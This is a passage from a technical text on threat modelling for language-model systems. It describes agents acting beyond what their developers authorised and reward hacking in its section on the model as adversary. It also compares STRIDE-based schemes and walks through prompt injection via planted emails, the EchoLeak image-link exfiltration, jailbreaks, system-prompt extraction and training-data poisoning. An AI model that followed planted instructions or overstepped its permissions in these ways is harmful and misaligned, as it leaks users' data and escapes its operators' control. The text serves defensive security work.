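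Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz argue that getting past a model's safety guardrails, which they call Alignment Bypass, amounts to privilege escalation, like gaining administrator rights on an ordinary server. A jailbreak gets past the guardrails but doesn't really escalate privileges, because the user gets forbidden text and no new access. Their case study also classifies an injected email as Alignment Bypass. A supplier who uses one to make the assistant send a competitor's price list has gained the use of someone else's rights. But the email didn't have to get past any guardrails, because sending a price list is an ordinary office task that no safety training would forbid. The old name, elevation of privilege, describes this attack better than the new one does.

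Moia and colleagues often assign several STRIDE letters to one risk. In their agent scenario, a malicious email with a hidden instruction counts as tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In their cloud application scenario, hidden instructions on a web page count as only the first three. Both attacks work in the same way, but the letters seem to differ because the email is assumed to make the agent run malicious code, while the web page is assumed only to change the model's behaviour. Assigning four of the six letters makes it unlikely that the right one is missing, but does little to narrow down the type of threat.

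### Adding a category or layers

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories unchanged and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. The new category covers prompt injection, unsafe tool invocation, reasoning subversion and context poisoning, which is the misuse of an agent's memory or context window.

ASTRIDE is also a tool that automates the analysis. The user submits a picture of the data-flow diagram, and three models that can read images each list the threats, with the affected components, a severity and suggested mitigations. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a language model built for step-by-step reasoning, then reconciles the three lists into one. Bandara and colleagues trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 software-generated diagrams with labelled threats. A low error on such data shows that the models have learned the labelling, but the labels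 may still miss threats that real agents face.

The extra letter prompts analysts to think about injection, which the original six do not reliably do. But A names the kind of system under attack, while the original categories each name a property that the attacker violates. If a planted instruction makes the office assistant send out the payroll, the threat belongs under both A and information disclosure. Bandara and colleagues' instructions to gpt-oss give "Prompt Injection" as an example category alongside spoofing, so in practice A splits into several narrower labels.

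In MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published in 2025, the analyst divides an agent system into layers and looks for threats in each one. The layers record where a threat arises, which the STRIDE letters do not. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also use layers this way. They place direct prompt injection in the user interface layer and injection through plugins in the application layer, although both count as Alignment Bypass. For the office assistant, this would separate the employee's chat box from the code that fetches email, and the two may well have different maintainers.

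The extra structure takes more effort to use. Shostack rates MAESTRO as very hard to learn and hard to use, partly because it doesn't follow the four-question routine that he considers the industry standard. But he didn't evaluate its coverage, and he made the comparison in a paper that promotes his own list.

### Putting a second list beside STRIDE

Shostack proposes leaving STRIDE unchanged and using PHANTOM-B alongside it. The table lists PHANTOM-B's eight threats, with examples from the office assistant.

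| Threat in PHANTOM-B | Example in the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The supplier's email contains a planted instruction |
| Hallucination | The reply refers to a contract clause that doesn't exist |
| Anthropomorphization | The developer expects "never quote salaries" to work as it would on a human employee |
| Non-explainability | Nobody can establish why the assistant wrote to one Anna and not the other |
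| Training issues | The model learned from false or deliberately planted documents |
| Over-reliance | Employees stop checking the delivery dates |
| Missing security engineering | The developers never threat-modelled the mail tool |
| Biases | The assistant answers some suppliers more curtly because of their names |

The list is meant for developers who call a model rather than train one, which limits what they can do about some of the threats. Shostack cites research by Souly and colleagues in which roughly 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes. A company that rents its model can't remove those documents and can only take the risk into account when choosing a model.

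Hallucination, non-explainability, bias, anthropomorphization and over-reliance can all occur without an attacker. The last two are mistakes made by the people around the model, and other adapted methods tend to be weak at finding such mistakes. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these methods on one company's system for processing customer emails. The methods found different threats and gave limited support for finding human-centred problems or weaknesses in the software supply chain.

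A second list can also be much longer than Shostack's. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) builds on an element-by-element STRIDE analysis of a healthcare assistant by adding entries from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks compiled by security practitioners. It groups the threats into three families: conventional attacks on the platform, attacks on the deployed model, and attacks through manipulated prompts or context. It then assigns them to eight boundaries in the system. This method records both the kind of threat and its location, but analysts have to learn several catalogues to use it.

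### Five cases under eight schemes

Five cases show how far the schemes agree. In the first, a customer persuades a chatbot to give instructions that its developer trained it to withhold. In the second, a supplier's email contains a planted instruction. In the third, someone plants false documents in the text that a developer collects for training. In the fourth, a model invents a citation and a user relies on it. In the fifth, an attacker or a programming error makes an assistant repeat the same search all night, and the provider charges for every token.

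An asterisk marks a placement that follows from a scheme's definitions or nearest entry, where its creators don't discuss exactly this case.

| Scheme | Jailbreak | Injected email | Poisoned training data | Invented citation | Runaway token bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE, original definitions | None* | Elevation of privilege* | Tampering, if the attacker lacked permission* | None* | Denial of service, if the system becomes unusable* |
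| STRIDE in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) | Tampering* | Tampering | Tampering | Tampering, as over-reliance* | Denial of service* |
| Taxonomy of Siva Kumar and colleagues | Perturbation or reprogramming* | Perturbation* | Poisoning | Unintentional, but no matching entry* | None* |
| STRIDE-AI (2022), Mauri and Damiani | None* | Tampering or elevation of privilege* | Spoofing, tampering | Denial of service* | Tampering* |
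| STRIDE-AI (2026), Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz | Elevation of privilege | Elevation of privilege | Tampering | None* | Denial of service* |
| *LLM in the Middle*, Moia and colleagues | Spoofing, tampering, disclosure, denial of service | Tampering, disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege | Spoofing, tampering, denial of service | None* | Denial of service |
| ASTRIDE, Bandara and colleagues | A* | A | Tampering* | None* | Denial of service* |
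| PHANTOM-B, Shostack | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Training issues | Hallucination | Missing security engineering* |

Analysts who look at how the injected email works call it tampering, because the supplier has altered what the model reads, while those who look at the result call it elevation of privilege, because the supplier ends up using the employee's rights. Both descriptions are accurate, so whether analysts chose the same label would be as poor a measure of repeatability here as it was for the unencrypted password.

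The original STRIDE has no category that naturally fits the jailbreak. The customer is an authorised user who changes no stored data and opens no file. The jailbreak counts as elevation of privilege only if we treat the model's refusal as a kind of access control. STRIDE-AI (2022) has the same problem, since its authorization property holds as long as only authorised parties send inputs and receive outputs. Moia and colleagues mention jailbreaks under an attacker who impersonates a user, which leaves out a customer who attempts one under their own name.

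Poisoned training data comes closest to a shared category, but the original definition of tampering covers only part of it. The definition covers an attacker who breaks into a company's training store and changes data without authorization, but not one who posts false documents on their own website for a developer's software to collect, since that attacker needs no one's permission. Siva Kumar and colleagues therefore mark poisoning as an attack that doesn't violate traditional authorization.

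Invented citations usually involve no attacker, so most schemes built on STRIDE leave them out. Two schemes fit them in only awkwardly. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* sorts OWASP's list into STRIDE and puts "Overreliance" under tampering, although a user who believes a false citation has not tampered with anything. Mauri and Damiani's definition of availability would make an invented citation a denial of service, which few engineers would think of. PHANTOM-B is the only scheme here that explicitly includes the problem, and Shostack uses invented references as one of his examples.

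The token bill would fall under denial of service, but that category describes a system becoming unusable, and the office assistant may work perfectly as its bill grows. Moia and colleagues mention financial loss under "Token wasting", but their example is an attacker with a stolen access key. A team that thought only about that attacker might protect the key and forget to set a spending limit.

### Prompts and categories

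Shostack's reply to this disagreement is that he intends PHANTOM-B as prompts "rather than categories", to help analysts move from a general threat to specific instances of it. He accepts that someone may discover a threat and then have trouble categorizing it.

Treating the list as a set of prompts works well while analysts are searching for threats. If one analyst finds the injected email by thinking about tampering and another finds it by thinking about agent attacks, arguing about the label would waste their time. Hernan and colleagues gave similar advice about STRIDE in 2006. PHANTOM-B does well by this standard, covering four of the five cases under their own headings. But a set of prompts can still be incomplete. The fifth case, the token bill, falls under missing security engineering, which Shostack describes as a catch-all, so the analyst depends on the ordinary STRIDE pass to identify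 denial of service.

The reply is less helpful once the threats have been found. A company that wants to know whether two teams agree, or whether this year's product has more injection problems than last year's, needs stable categories so that it can count similar threats together. It also needs to decide what to do about each threat. PHANTOM-B deliberately omits defences because Shostack thinks that they change faster than the threats and that other sources cover them well. This is reasonable for a short checklist, but the original STRIDE categories also helped people choose defences.

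### Where the lookup for controls fails

Microsoft tried to preserve that function in 2019. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) lists mitigations for each attack in the new taxonomy and gives a "traditional parallel", the conventional security problem the attack most resembles. When an attacker exploits a bug in the software beneath a model, the parallel is exact and the usual remedies apply. Looking up remedies this way also works fairly well for model inversion. Its parallel is information disclosure, and the suggested mitigations include strong access control and a limit on the number of queries.

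The parallels for attacks on the model's own behaviour are looser. When an attacker alters an input to get a particular answer from the model, Marshall and colleagues compare the attack to remote elevation of privilege. In ordinary software, that category would lead to an authorization check, but the mitigations they list include training the model on examples of such attacks and comparing its answers on the original input and a simplified copy. If the altered input only makes the model give some wrong answer, they compare the attack to denial of service, but recommend the same mitigations as for one of the attacks they compare to elevation of privilege. For model stealing, in which an attacker builds a copy of a model by querying it, they suggest a combination of tampering and information disclosure, followed by a question mark.

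The standard STRIDE controls also fail to protect the office assistant from the injected email. If the analyst files the email under tampering, the control is an integrity check such as a digital signature. The supplier's signature would correctly show that nobody had altered the email since it was signed, but the planted sentence would still be there. Filing it under spoofing leads to authentication, which correctly confirms that the email came from the supplier. Filing it under elevation of privilege leads to an authorization check, which the assistant passes because it is acting with the employee's rights.

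Moia and colleagues' tables show that an engineer could not tell from the STRIDE letters alone which defences to use. They give the malicious email the same four letters as an attacker who abuses poorly isolated cloud infrastructure. Both sets of defences include isolated execution and minimum permissions. The other defences for the email are ways of handling input, such as detecting malicious content, formatting the prompt, and sanitising and validating the text, while those for the infrastructure include software updates and vulnerability scans.

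Mauri and Damiani's solar example suggests why a control can stop some threats in a STRIDE category but miss others. Devices at the power plant sign each sensor reading, so an attacker can't easily slip foreign readings into the training data. The labels for those readings are added later, on another platform, where an attacker could switch them without invalidating the signature. Both attacks are tampering, and only a diagram that shows where the readings are signed and where the labels are added makes clear which attack the signature stops. They concede that a list of threats is of limited use without guidance on controls, and wrote in 2022 that no control framework designed for machine-learning models was available.

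For a language-model application, a threat's location is often a better guide to choosing controls than its category. Whether the analyst classifies the injected email as tampering, elevation of privilege or A, the dependable controls are still the limits on flow 8, the model's output.

### When the adversary is a component

These schemes usually place the adversary outside the system or among the people who run it. In tests in 2026, agents acted beyond what their developers had authorised. An analyst therefore has to consider the model itself as a possible source of harm, without assuming it has anything like human malice.

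The 2019 taxonomy came close to this with two of its unintentional failures. Reward hacking occurs when a system trained by trial and error scores well in a way its designers did not intend. Side effects occur when a system damages its surroundings while pursuing its goal, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. Siva Kumar and colleagues separated these failures from attacks because no adversary is involved. That distinction matters less to the victim when an agent can search files and send mail. Kohnfelder and Garg's original definition of a threat included harm that was not malicious, so it covers these failures as well as attacks.

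A STRIDE analysis needs only a small change if the diagram already has a trust boundary across flow 8. The analyst still asks how each of the six threats could affect the model, but also asks how the model's output could affect everything else. The output could include a false claim that the employee has approved a message, overwrite an order record, remove a log entry, send out a confidential file, run up costs or request a tool the model isn't authorized to use.

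These are threats to ordinary software, so the lookup works again. The application code can accept an approval only from the employee's own login, never from text the model produced. It can also cap the number of calls and write the log where no tool can reach it. Least privilege blocks access to files and tools the task doesn't need. These controls apply regardless of why the model produced the request, even if the cause was a sentence planted by a supplier.

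## Deciding when a model's output is information disclosure

### The classical test

If the office assistant emails the payroll to the supplier, any analyst will call it information disclosure, because nobody meant the supplier to have that information. Under Hernan and colleagues' definition of confidentiality, the analyst has to establish who received the information and whether anyone meant them to have it.

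The test is quick to apply in ordinary software because the information usually sits in a file or record with an owner and a list of permitted readers. A program either releases the record or withholds it, and the harm comes from the wrong person reading it. A language model's output may meet none of these conditions.

An analyst can't identify information disclosure just by seeing that a model has produced text. Producing text is the model's normal function, whether or not the text contains a secret, whereas a web server that sends a private file to a stranger has malfunctioned.

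A reply can also disclose a secret without stating it. Suppose a member of a two-person team asks the assistant for the team's total salary cost. The assistant gives the total, and the employee subtracts their own salary to get their colleague's. A filter that searches replies for individual salaries would not block this reply.

Some text is harmful whoever reads it, such as instructions for making a poison, even if every fact in them came from a library book. Moia and colleagues list sensitive data, illicit content and copyrighted data together as things a model may generate unintentionally. Access controls can keep personal data from the wrong reader, but they don't stop a model from writing bomb-making instructions or settle a copyright dispute. An analyst who classifies all of these as information disclosure will often choose the wrong controls.

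### Microsoft's AI bug bar

A bug bar is a table that assigns a severity level to each type of vulnerability. Microsoft's bug bar for AI systems, which it uses to sort the reports it receives, has a class called "Inferential Information Disclosure". This class covers cases where an attacker learns something by using the model through its normal interface. If an attacker gets the same data from a misconfigured storage account, Microsoft's older "Information Disclosure" definition applies instead.

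Within the new class, severity depends on how sensitive the affected data is.

| Vulnerability | What the attacker learns | Confidential or highly confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Attribute inference | An unknown detail of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
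| Training data reconstruction | A copy of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Property inference | A fact about the training set as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Model theft | The model's design or its trained numbers | Critical | Important | Low |
| Input extraction | What another user typed | Important | Low | Low |

Microsoft counts an inference as a vulnerability only if the attacker can reach a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy, but gives no figure for "sufficient".

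The document covers harmful content in a separate part and assigns it no severity. Microsoft decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation, based on factors such as how detailed the response was, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model.

### Seven cases

The table below applies the classical test and the bug bar to seven outputs. An asterisk means that Microsoft doesn't discuss that exact case, but the placement follows from its definitions.

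| Output | Whose information it is | Who was entitled to it | What the recipient could have learned without the model | Microsoft's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another user's input | The other user's | That user and the service's operator | Nothing | Input extraction: Important or Low |
| A confidential file retrieved for the wrong person | The company's, and that of the people named in it | The file's intended readers | Nothing, unless the file was already open to them | Information disclosure, or prompt injection if an attacker caused it* |
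| Memorised training text | The writer's, or that of the person described | Everyone, if it was published; otherwise the people its owner chose | The same text, if it was published | Training data reconstruction: Important, Moderate or Low |
| The fact that a record was in the training data | The person's whom the record describes | Whoever assembled the data | Usually no more than a guess | Membership inference: Moderate or Low |
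| The system prompt | The developer's | The developer's staff | A rough idea, from how the application behaves | Not a vulnerability |
| Dangerous know-how from public sources | Nobody's in particular | Everyone, source by source | The same facts, with more time and skill | Content issue without a severity, if in scope |
| An invented personal detail | Nobody's, though it concerns a real person | Nobody | Nothing, because it is false | No clear entry* |

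The classical test gives a clear answer for another user's input. For the other six, analysts may disagree about who was entitled to the information, whether there was any information to disclose, or whether entitlement is relevant to the harm.

### Another user's input and the wrong file

Even a clear leak of private data can fall under either of two Microsoft headings, depending on whether someone inferred the data from the model. Moia and colleagues mention a problem with ChatGPT's open-source software that leaked users' names, email addresses and credit card numbers. Nobody had inferred those details from the model, so under Microsoft's definitions this would be ordinary information disclosure. The victims lose the same privacy either way, but the distinction helps engineers locate the fault, either in the surrounding code or in what the model was given or trained on.

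When a model's output includes text from a confidential file, the question is whether the user had permission to read it. Suppose a sales employee asks the office assistant about a supplier, and the retrieval index returns a passage from the payroll file. If the index ignored the file's access list, the fault is a missing access check, and the analyst can treat it like any other. But somebody may have saved the file in a shared folder years ago with an access list that lets the whole company read it, and nobody noticed because nobody went looking. The assistant's search matches passages by meaning, so it may return the file for a question about something else.

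The access list allowed the sales employee to read the payroll, but Hernan and colleagues' definition of information disclosure depends on who was *intended* to have access, and the employee probably wasn't. Two careful analysts could therefore disagree about whether the same output was information disclosure.

Analysts can use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, to decide whether a model's output is information disclosure. The theory holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. The analyst describes a flow by stating who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and under what conditions it passes. For example, the payroll office can appropriately send an employee's salary to a manager for a pay review.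 If a model gives the manager that salary in an answer about a supplier, the flow breaks the norm, even though the recipient and the data are the same.

An access list records who may read a file but not for what purpose. This limitation matters most when a model draws conclusions. Colleagues can usually see one another's calendars to arrange meetings. If a colleague asks an assistant why Anna is away every Tuesday and it infers from her appointments that she is having medical treatment, it has used only entries the colleague was allowed to read. Under contextual integrity this is still a disclosure, because Anna shared her calendar for scheduling. Microsoft's bug bar has no obvious row for it, since the inference doesn't reveal training data, the model's design or another user's input.

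Contextual integrity makes the analyst's job longer, because somebody has to write down the norms and people in the same company may not agree on them. It improves repeatability only after the norms have been written down.

### Memorised training text

Moia and colleagues cite empirical studies showing that models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. They warn that this data may include an organisation's proprietary material if the developer used it for fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of text.

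A common way to measure memorisation is to give the model the opening of a training passage and check whether its continuation matches the original. The resulting rate can be too high as a measure of disclosure, because the test counts a software licence that appears on thousands of websites the same as a private address. The tester must also already have the opening of the passage, which a stranger might not. The rate can also be too low, since a different prompt might have produced a passage that this one did not.

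Microsoft's example of training data reconstruction covers only copies that "would not have been possible without access to the model". A copy of a published novel fails that condition because anyone can buy the book, and the bug bar would rate public data as Low anyway. The publisher may still object to the copying, but over copyright rather than secrecy.

If the company fine-tunes the office assistant on ten years of its correspondence, the assistant's replies can disclose information. A reply that repeats a paragraph from an old settlement letter gives the reader something they could not have found elsewhere. Removing the letter from the retrieval index would not prevent this, because the text is stored in the model's weights. The company would have to filter such letters out before training, or restrict the model to people entitled to read all of them.

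### Membership inference and the formal definitions

An attacker can sometimes learn that a record was in the training data without extracting any of its text. In this attack, called membership inference, the attacker guesses a record and uses the model's outputs to check the guess. If a clinic trained a model only on its addiction patients' records, confirming that a person's record was in the training data reveals that they were an addiction patient there. Microsoft rates membership inference Moderate at most, one level below its rating for reconstructing a confidential record. That seems too low for the clinic's patients, because confirming membership is enough to disclose their confidential information.

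Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI (2022) defines confidentiality in two ways, which lead to different conclusions about language models. Under the general definition, a model preserves confidentiality if running it reveals nothing beyond its input and output. This works for a model that outputs a prediction about a solar panel. But the office assistant could disclose nearly anything and still meet the definition, even if it emailed the entire payroll to the supplier, because the salaries would be part of its output.

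The other definition concerns the training set and is more useful. Call the training set *f*, one of its entries *e*, and the model trained on it *F*. Now replace *e* with a random entry *r* and train a second model, *F′*, on the result:

*f′* = *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}

The training set is confidential if, for any entry *e*, someone who observes *F* can infer the same information about *e* as someone who observes *F′*. In the clinic's case, a person who observes the model should learn no more about a patient than if the patient's record had not been in the training set.

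Mauri and Damiani give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item by finding the most similar training item and copying its label. The training set is part of the model, so anyone who receives the model also receives all the training data.

This definition is close to differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006. According to *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), differential privacy replaced the practice of removing names and other identifiers from published data and assuming that this made people anonymous. Some combinations of the remaining details were unique, so anyone with background information could use them to identify a person. A filter that only deletes names from the office assistant's replies has the same weakness.

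Differential privacy instead limits how much any one entry can affect the result. Let *M* be the training procedure, *D* and *D′* two training sets that differ in one entry, and *S* any set of possible results. Then *M* is differentially private with parameter ε if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Training procedures achieve this by adding random noise, and a smaller ε requires more noise.

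Mauri and Damiani's definition resembles the case where ε is zero, because it requires the same inference, not just a similar one. Read strictly, the definition is too demanding, because a model that met it would have learned nothing from its training. If replacing any single entry makes no visible difference, an engineer could replace every entry in turn with random data and end up with an indistinguishable model. Differential privacy avoids this by allowing each entry a small influence, which makes it a practical goal.

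Both definitions protect one entry at a time, but a secret may appear in many. If a hundred documents contain somebody's home address, replacing one of them barely changes the model. The guarantee for all hundred together allows a factor of e^(100ε). With ε = 0.1, that is about 22,000, which gives no protection in practice.

Mauri and Damiani don't apply their definition consistently in their tables. The definition concerns a labelled training set, and they extend it to validation and augmented data, but their general table lists no confidentiality requirement for any of the three. It does list one for the deployed model, where the known attacks include membership inference. An analyst who starts from the training data will therefore miss a leak that they would find by starting from the model.

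The paper's appendix lists eight data assets for the solar power plant and assigns information disclosure to none of them, not even raw data, although the general table lists it for raw data. This could be deliberate, since readings from solar panels may not be secret. But the plant's design includes an Anonymity agent that strips metadata from incoming readings, which suggests that somebody thought part of the data was sensitive.

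### The system prompt

Experts disagree most directly about the system prompt. Microsoft's bug bar states that extracting a service's system prompt is not a vulnerability. OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications gives system prompt leakage its own entry, LLM07, separate from sensitive information disclosure, LLM02. Shostack regards both entries as specific cases of STRIDE's information disclosure and cites them as an example of how little OWASP's list adds to existing threats.

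By the classical test, Shostack is right that extracting a system prompt is information disclosure, because the developer may not have intended users to read it. OWASP's separate entry for system prompt leaks can still be useful, because they call for different work than leaks of customer records. The company should respond to a leaked record by better checking who can retrieve it, while the developer should respond to a leaked prompt by reviewing what it contained.

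The office assistant's prompt says to be brief and never to quote salaries. A supplier who reads that gains almost nothing. If the prompt also contained the mail server's password, the supplier could read everyone's email. A password should never be in the context window, where a prompt injection might expose it. A sound rule is to write every system prompt as if users will read it. An analyst can then follow Microsoft in not treating disclosure of the prompt itself as a threat, and still record a threat for each secret inside it.

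The choice of rule affects test results. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz counted an attack as successful if the chatbot went beyond its task, disclosed the contents of its system prompt or generated prohibited content. Microsoft's rule would not count disclosing the prompt. The study reports results by type of attack, not by outcome, so readers cannot recalculate the fall from 80% to 15% under Microsoft's rule.

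### Dangerous know-how and inferential leakage

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a toxic gas, and it assembles an answer from public textbooks. However dangerous the answer is, it is not information disclosure in STRIDE's sense, because the user was entitled to read those textbooks and no confidential record reached the wrong person.

Microsoft treats such an answer as a content issue, and two of its entries suggest different conclusions. The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material covers content that demonstrates information "not readily available publicly", which seems to exclude the textbook answer. The entry on malicious uses covers content that greatly reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed for a harmful act, particularly when it reveals or synthesises information that isn't widely available. A clear summary of twenty scattered sources could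 meet that description even if each source is public.

Glukhov and colleagues offer a way to measure what the recipient gained. Suppose a question has one correct answer that the developer wants to withhold. Let *p* be the probability that the recipient assigns to that answer before using the model, and *q* the probability afterwards. They define the leakage as

leakage = *q* × log(*q* / *p*)

The results below use natural logarithms.

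| Belief before | Belief after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.16 |

In the second and third rows, the recipient's belief rises ninefold. The logarithm alone would give the two rows the same score, although one recipient is now nearly sure and the other is still guessing. Glukhov and colleagues multiply by *q* so that the scores differ. The fourth recipient already knew the answer and learned nothing, and the fifth is now less confident in the truth.

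The measure adds up the leakage for all forbidden answers. It also covers a whole series of exchanges, because individually harmless answers may be informative together. A developer who wants a guarantee must keep the expected leakage below a limit ε for every recipient considered and every possible set of *k* questions.

Glukhov and colleagues' guarantee resembles differential privacy but, unlike it, requires the analyst to supply a list of secrets and an estimate of what an observer already believes. In their experiments, they used multiple-choice questions and a language model as the recipient so they could read off the recipient's probabilities, which nobody can do with a human stranger.

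The measure also shows that "available elsewhere" and "already known" are different baselines. A student might need a month in a library to find what the chatbot explains in a minute. The information is public, so Microsoft's entry on chemical weapons may not apply, but the leakage is large because the student's belief before asking was close to zero. For a safety team, "already known" is the baseline closer to the harm.

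An analyst could use the same formula for ordinary secrets. If there are four salary bands and a colleague thinks Anna is equally likely to be in any of them, a reply that makes the colleague 90% sure of the right one leaks 1.15. A new payroll manager who asks the same question learns just as much but is entitled to know. The analyst therefore still has to decide whether the person should have the information, because the formula measures only how much they learned.

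### An invented personal detail

The office assistant might state that Anna has a criminal conviction when she has none. The reader may believe it, and Anna may suffer for it, but this is not information disclosure because no confidential fact has reached anyone.

Microsoft's closest content category is information integrity, which covers false content created with intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding. A model's mistake about Anna involves no such intent. The mistake would fall under hallucination on Shostack's list, and an FMEA would record it as the assistant failing to describe people correctly.

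Invented details matter here mainly because they can look exactly like a leak. In Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's case study, a chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customer emails. A planted email led it to print what appeared to be a database of usernames and passwords. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz describe this as the model dumping the user database, but they mention no such database and no tool that could read one. The model may have made up the passwords, as it would whenever a list of passwords seems likely to come next in the text.

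The test showed that the model follows planted instructions. It also showed a disclosure if the passwords came from a document in the retrieval index, but not if the model invented them. An analyst can check which happened by searching for the passwords in everything the model could have read. Without that search, the analyst may spend the budget protecting data that doesn't exist.

A company that rents its model can't search the training data, so it can't rule out that an unfamiliar phone number in the output was memorised. It can check whether the number is real and belongs to the person named. If it does, the model is unlikely to have produced it by chance.

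### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant much like the one in the running example. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An outsider sent an email with planted instructions. Later, an employee asked Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Its answer included an image whose web address contained confidential data. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, and the request carried the data to the attacker's server.

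Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers.

This is clearly information disclosure by the classical test, because an outsider could obtain a company's internal data. But the people and organisations that classified it have labelled it in different ways.

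| Source of the label | Label |
|---|---|
| Title of Microsoft's vulnerability record | Information disclosure |
| Type of weakness in the same record | Injection |
| Aim Security | "LLM Scope Violation" |
| Reddy and Gujral | Privilege escalation, plus several OWASP categories |
| Microsoft's AI bug bar | Prompt injection: Critical* |

The OWASP categories include prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, sensitive information disclosure and overreliance. The weakness type recorded for CVE-2025-32711 has changed from command injection, in the copy kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE, 2025), to the broader class of injection, in the current record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database also scored its severity differently, at 9.3 and 7.5 out of 10, partly because Microsoft counted some damage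 to integrity as well as to confidentiality.

These labels are compatible because injection is the cause, the use of the employee's rights is the means, and disclosure is the effect. Confusion arises when somebody has to choose one. Microsoft tends to title its records by effect, as in Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, which covers another Copilot flaw. But Microsoft's AI bug bar sorts by cause, so EchoLeak belongs under prompt injection and not under inferential information disclosure. A company that counted disclosures using only the bug bar's disclosure class would miss EchoLeak.

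EchoLeak also shows an easy mistake to make with the classical test. The employee who read Copilot's answer was entitled to the internal data in it, so an analyst who asked only whether the reader was permitted to see the reply would have found no fault. The disclosure happened when the employee's software contacted another server. On the diagram of the office assistant, flow 10 carries the confirmation to the employee, and an image in that message would create an eleventh flow that is missing from the diagram. Shostack's suggested questions for analysts include which data the model can access and where that information can be disclosed, and EchoLeak depended on the second.

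The company may not be able to see the extra recipient. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a related flaw, Shadowleak, in a ChatGPT research agent connected to Gmail. The request to the attacker's address came from the provider's servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or the company's monitoring. Researchers demonstrated the attack and reported it in June 2025, and there is no evidence that anyone used it against the public.

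### A decision procedure

An analyst who finds a worrying output can work through these steps in order:

1. **Trace the information.** Search for it in the context window, the data stores and any training data the company holds. If it has no source and is false, record an invented output and stop. If the output is the system prompt, apply the remaining steps to each secret inside it.
2. **Check whether it has an owner.** If the information belongs to nobody and would do the same harm whoever read it, pass it to the people who handle harmful content.
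3. **List every recipient.** Include any server that a link or image in the output could contact.
4. **Decide whether each recipient was entitled to the information for this purpose.** If nobody has ever decided, ask the owner and write down the answer, so that the next analyst applies the same rule.
5. **Compare with what the recipient could have learned without the model.** If they could have found the same thing about as easily, give the case a low priority. Otherwise, record information disclosure.
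6. **Record the cause separately.** It might be a missing access check, a planted instruction, memorised text or an inference, and each needs a different control.

The total for the two-person team came from payroll data. The employee who asked for it was entitled to know their own salary but not their colleague's, which they had no other easy way to learn. They could infer it from the total, so tightening access to individual salary records would not prevent the disclosure. The payroll tool should instead withhold totals for very small groups, which a few lines of ordinary code can enforce.

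## Running a failure mode and effects analysis on a language model

An FMEA worksheet can record failures that involve no attacker, such as the office assistant giving a wrong delivery date. It can also record attacks if the analyst can say what each part of the system should do.

### Four rows of the worksheet

The analyst fills in a row from left to right, starting with the function, which needs to be specific enough to test. "State the delivery date in the current order record" is better than "Summarise the order", because a tester can compare the date with the record, whereas almost any summary would satisfy the vaguer function.

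The analyst can look for failure modes by asking how the part might lose its function altogether, do too little, do too much or do something unintended. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) sorted the failures of training-data filters this way in *Beyond the ML Model*. The assistant's file search, for example, might return nothing, miss the newest order, include other suppliers' orders, or open a file the employee is not allowed to read.

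| Part | Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, summarising an order | State the delivery date in the current order record | Gives a different date | The email thread mentions two dates, or the search returned an old order | The employee promises a date the company can't meet | The employee reads the summary |
| Model, answering a policy question | State only rules that appear in the retrieved policy documents | Invents a rule | The search found no relevant passage, and the model produced a plausible rule | A customer relies on the rule, and the company must honour it or argue | None |
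| Address lookup and sending tool | Send the file only to the person the employee meant | Sends it to the other Anna | The lookup takes the first match for "Anna" | The wrong person reads a confidential file, and nobody can recall it | The employee approves the message |
| Model, reading an outside email | Use the email as information and never as an instruction | Follows a planted instruction | An attacker wrote it, and nothing in the context window enforces the difference | Anything the assistant's tools allow | Tags around outside text, limits on the tools |

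Something close to the invented policy has already come up in court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had given inaccurate information about bereavement fares (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*).

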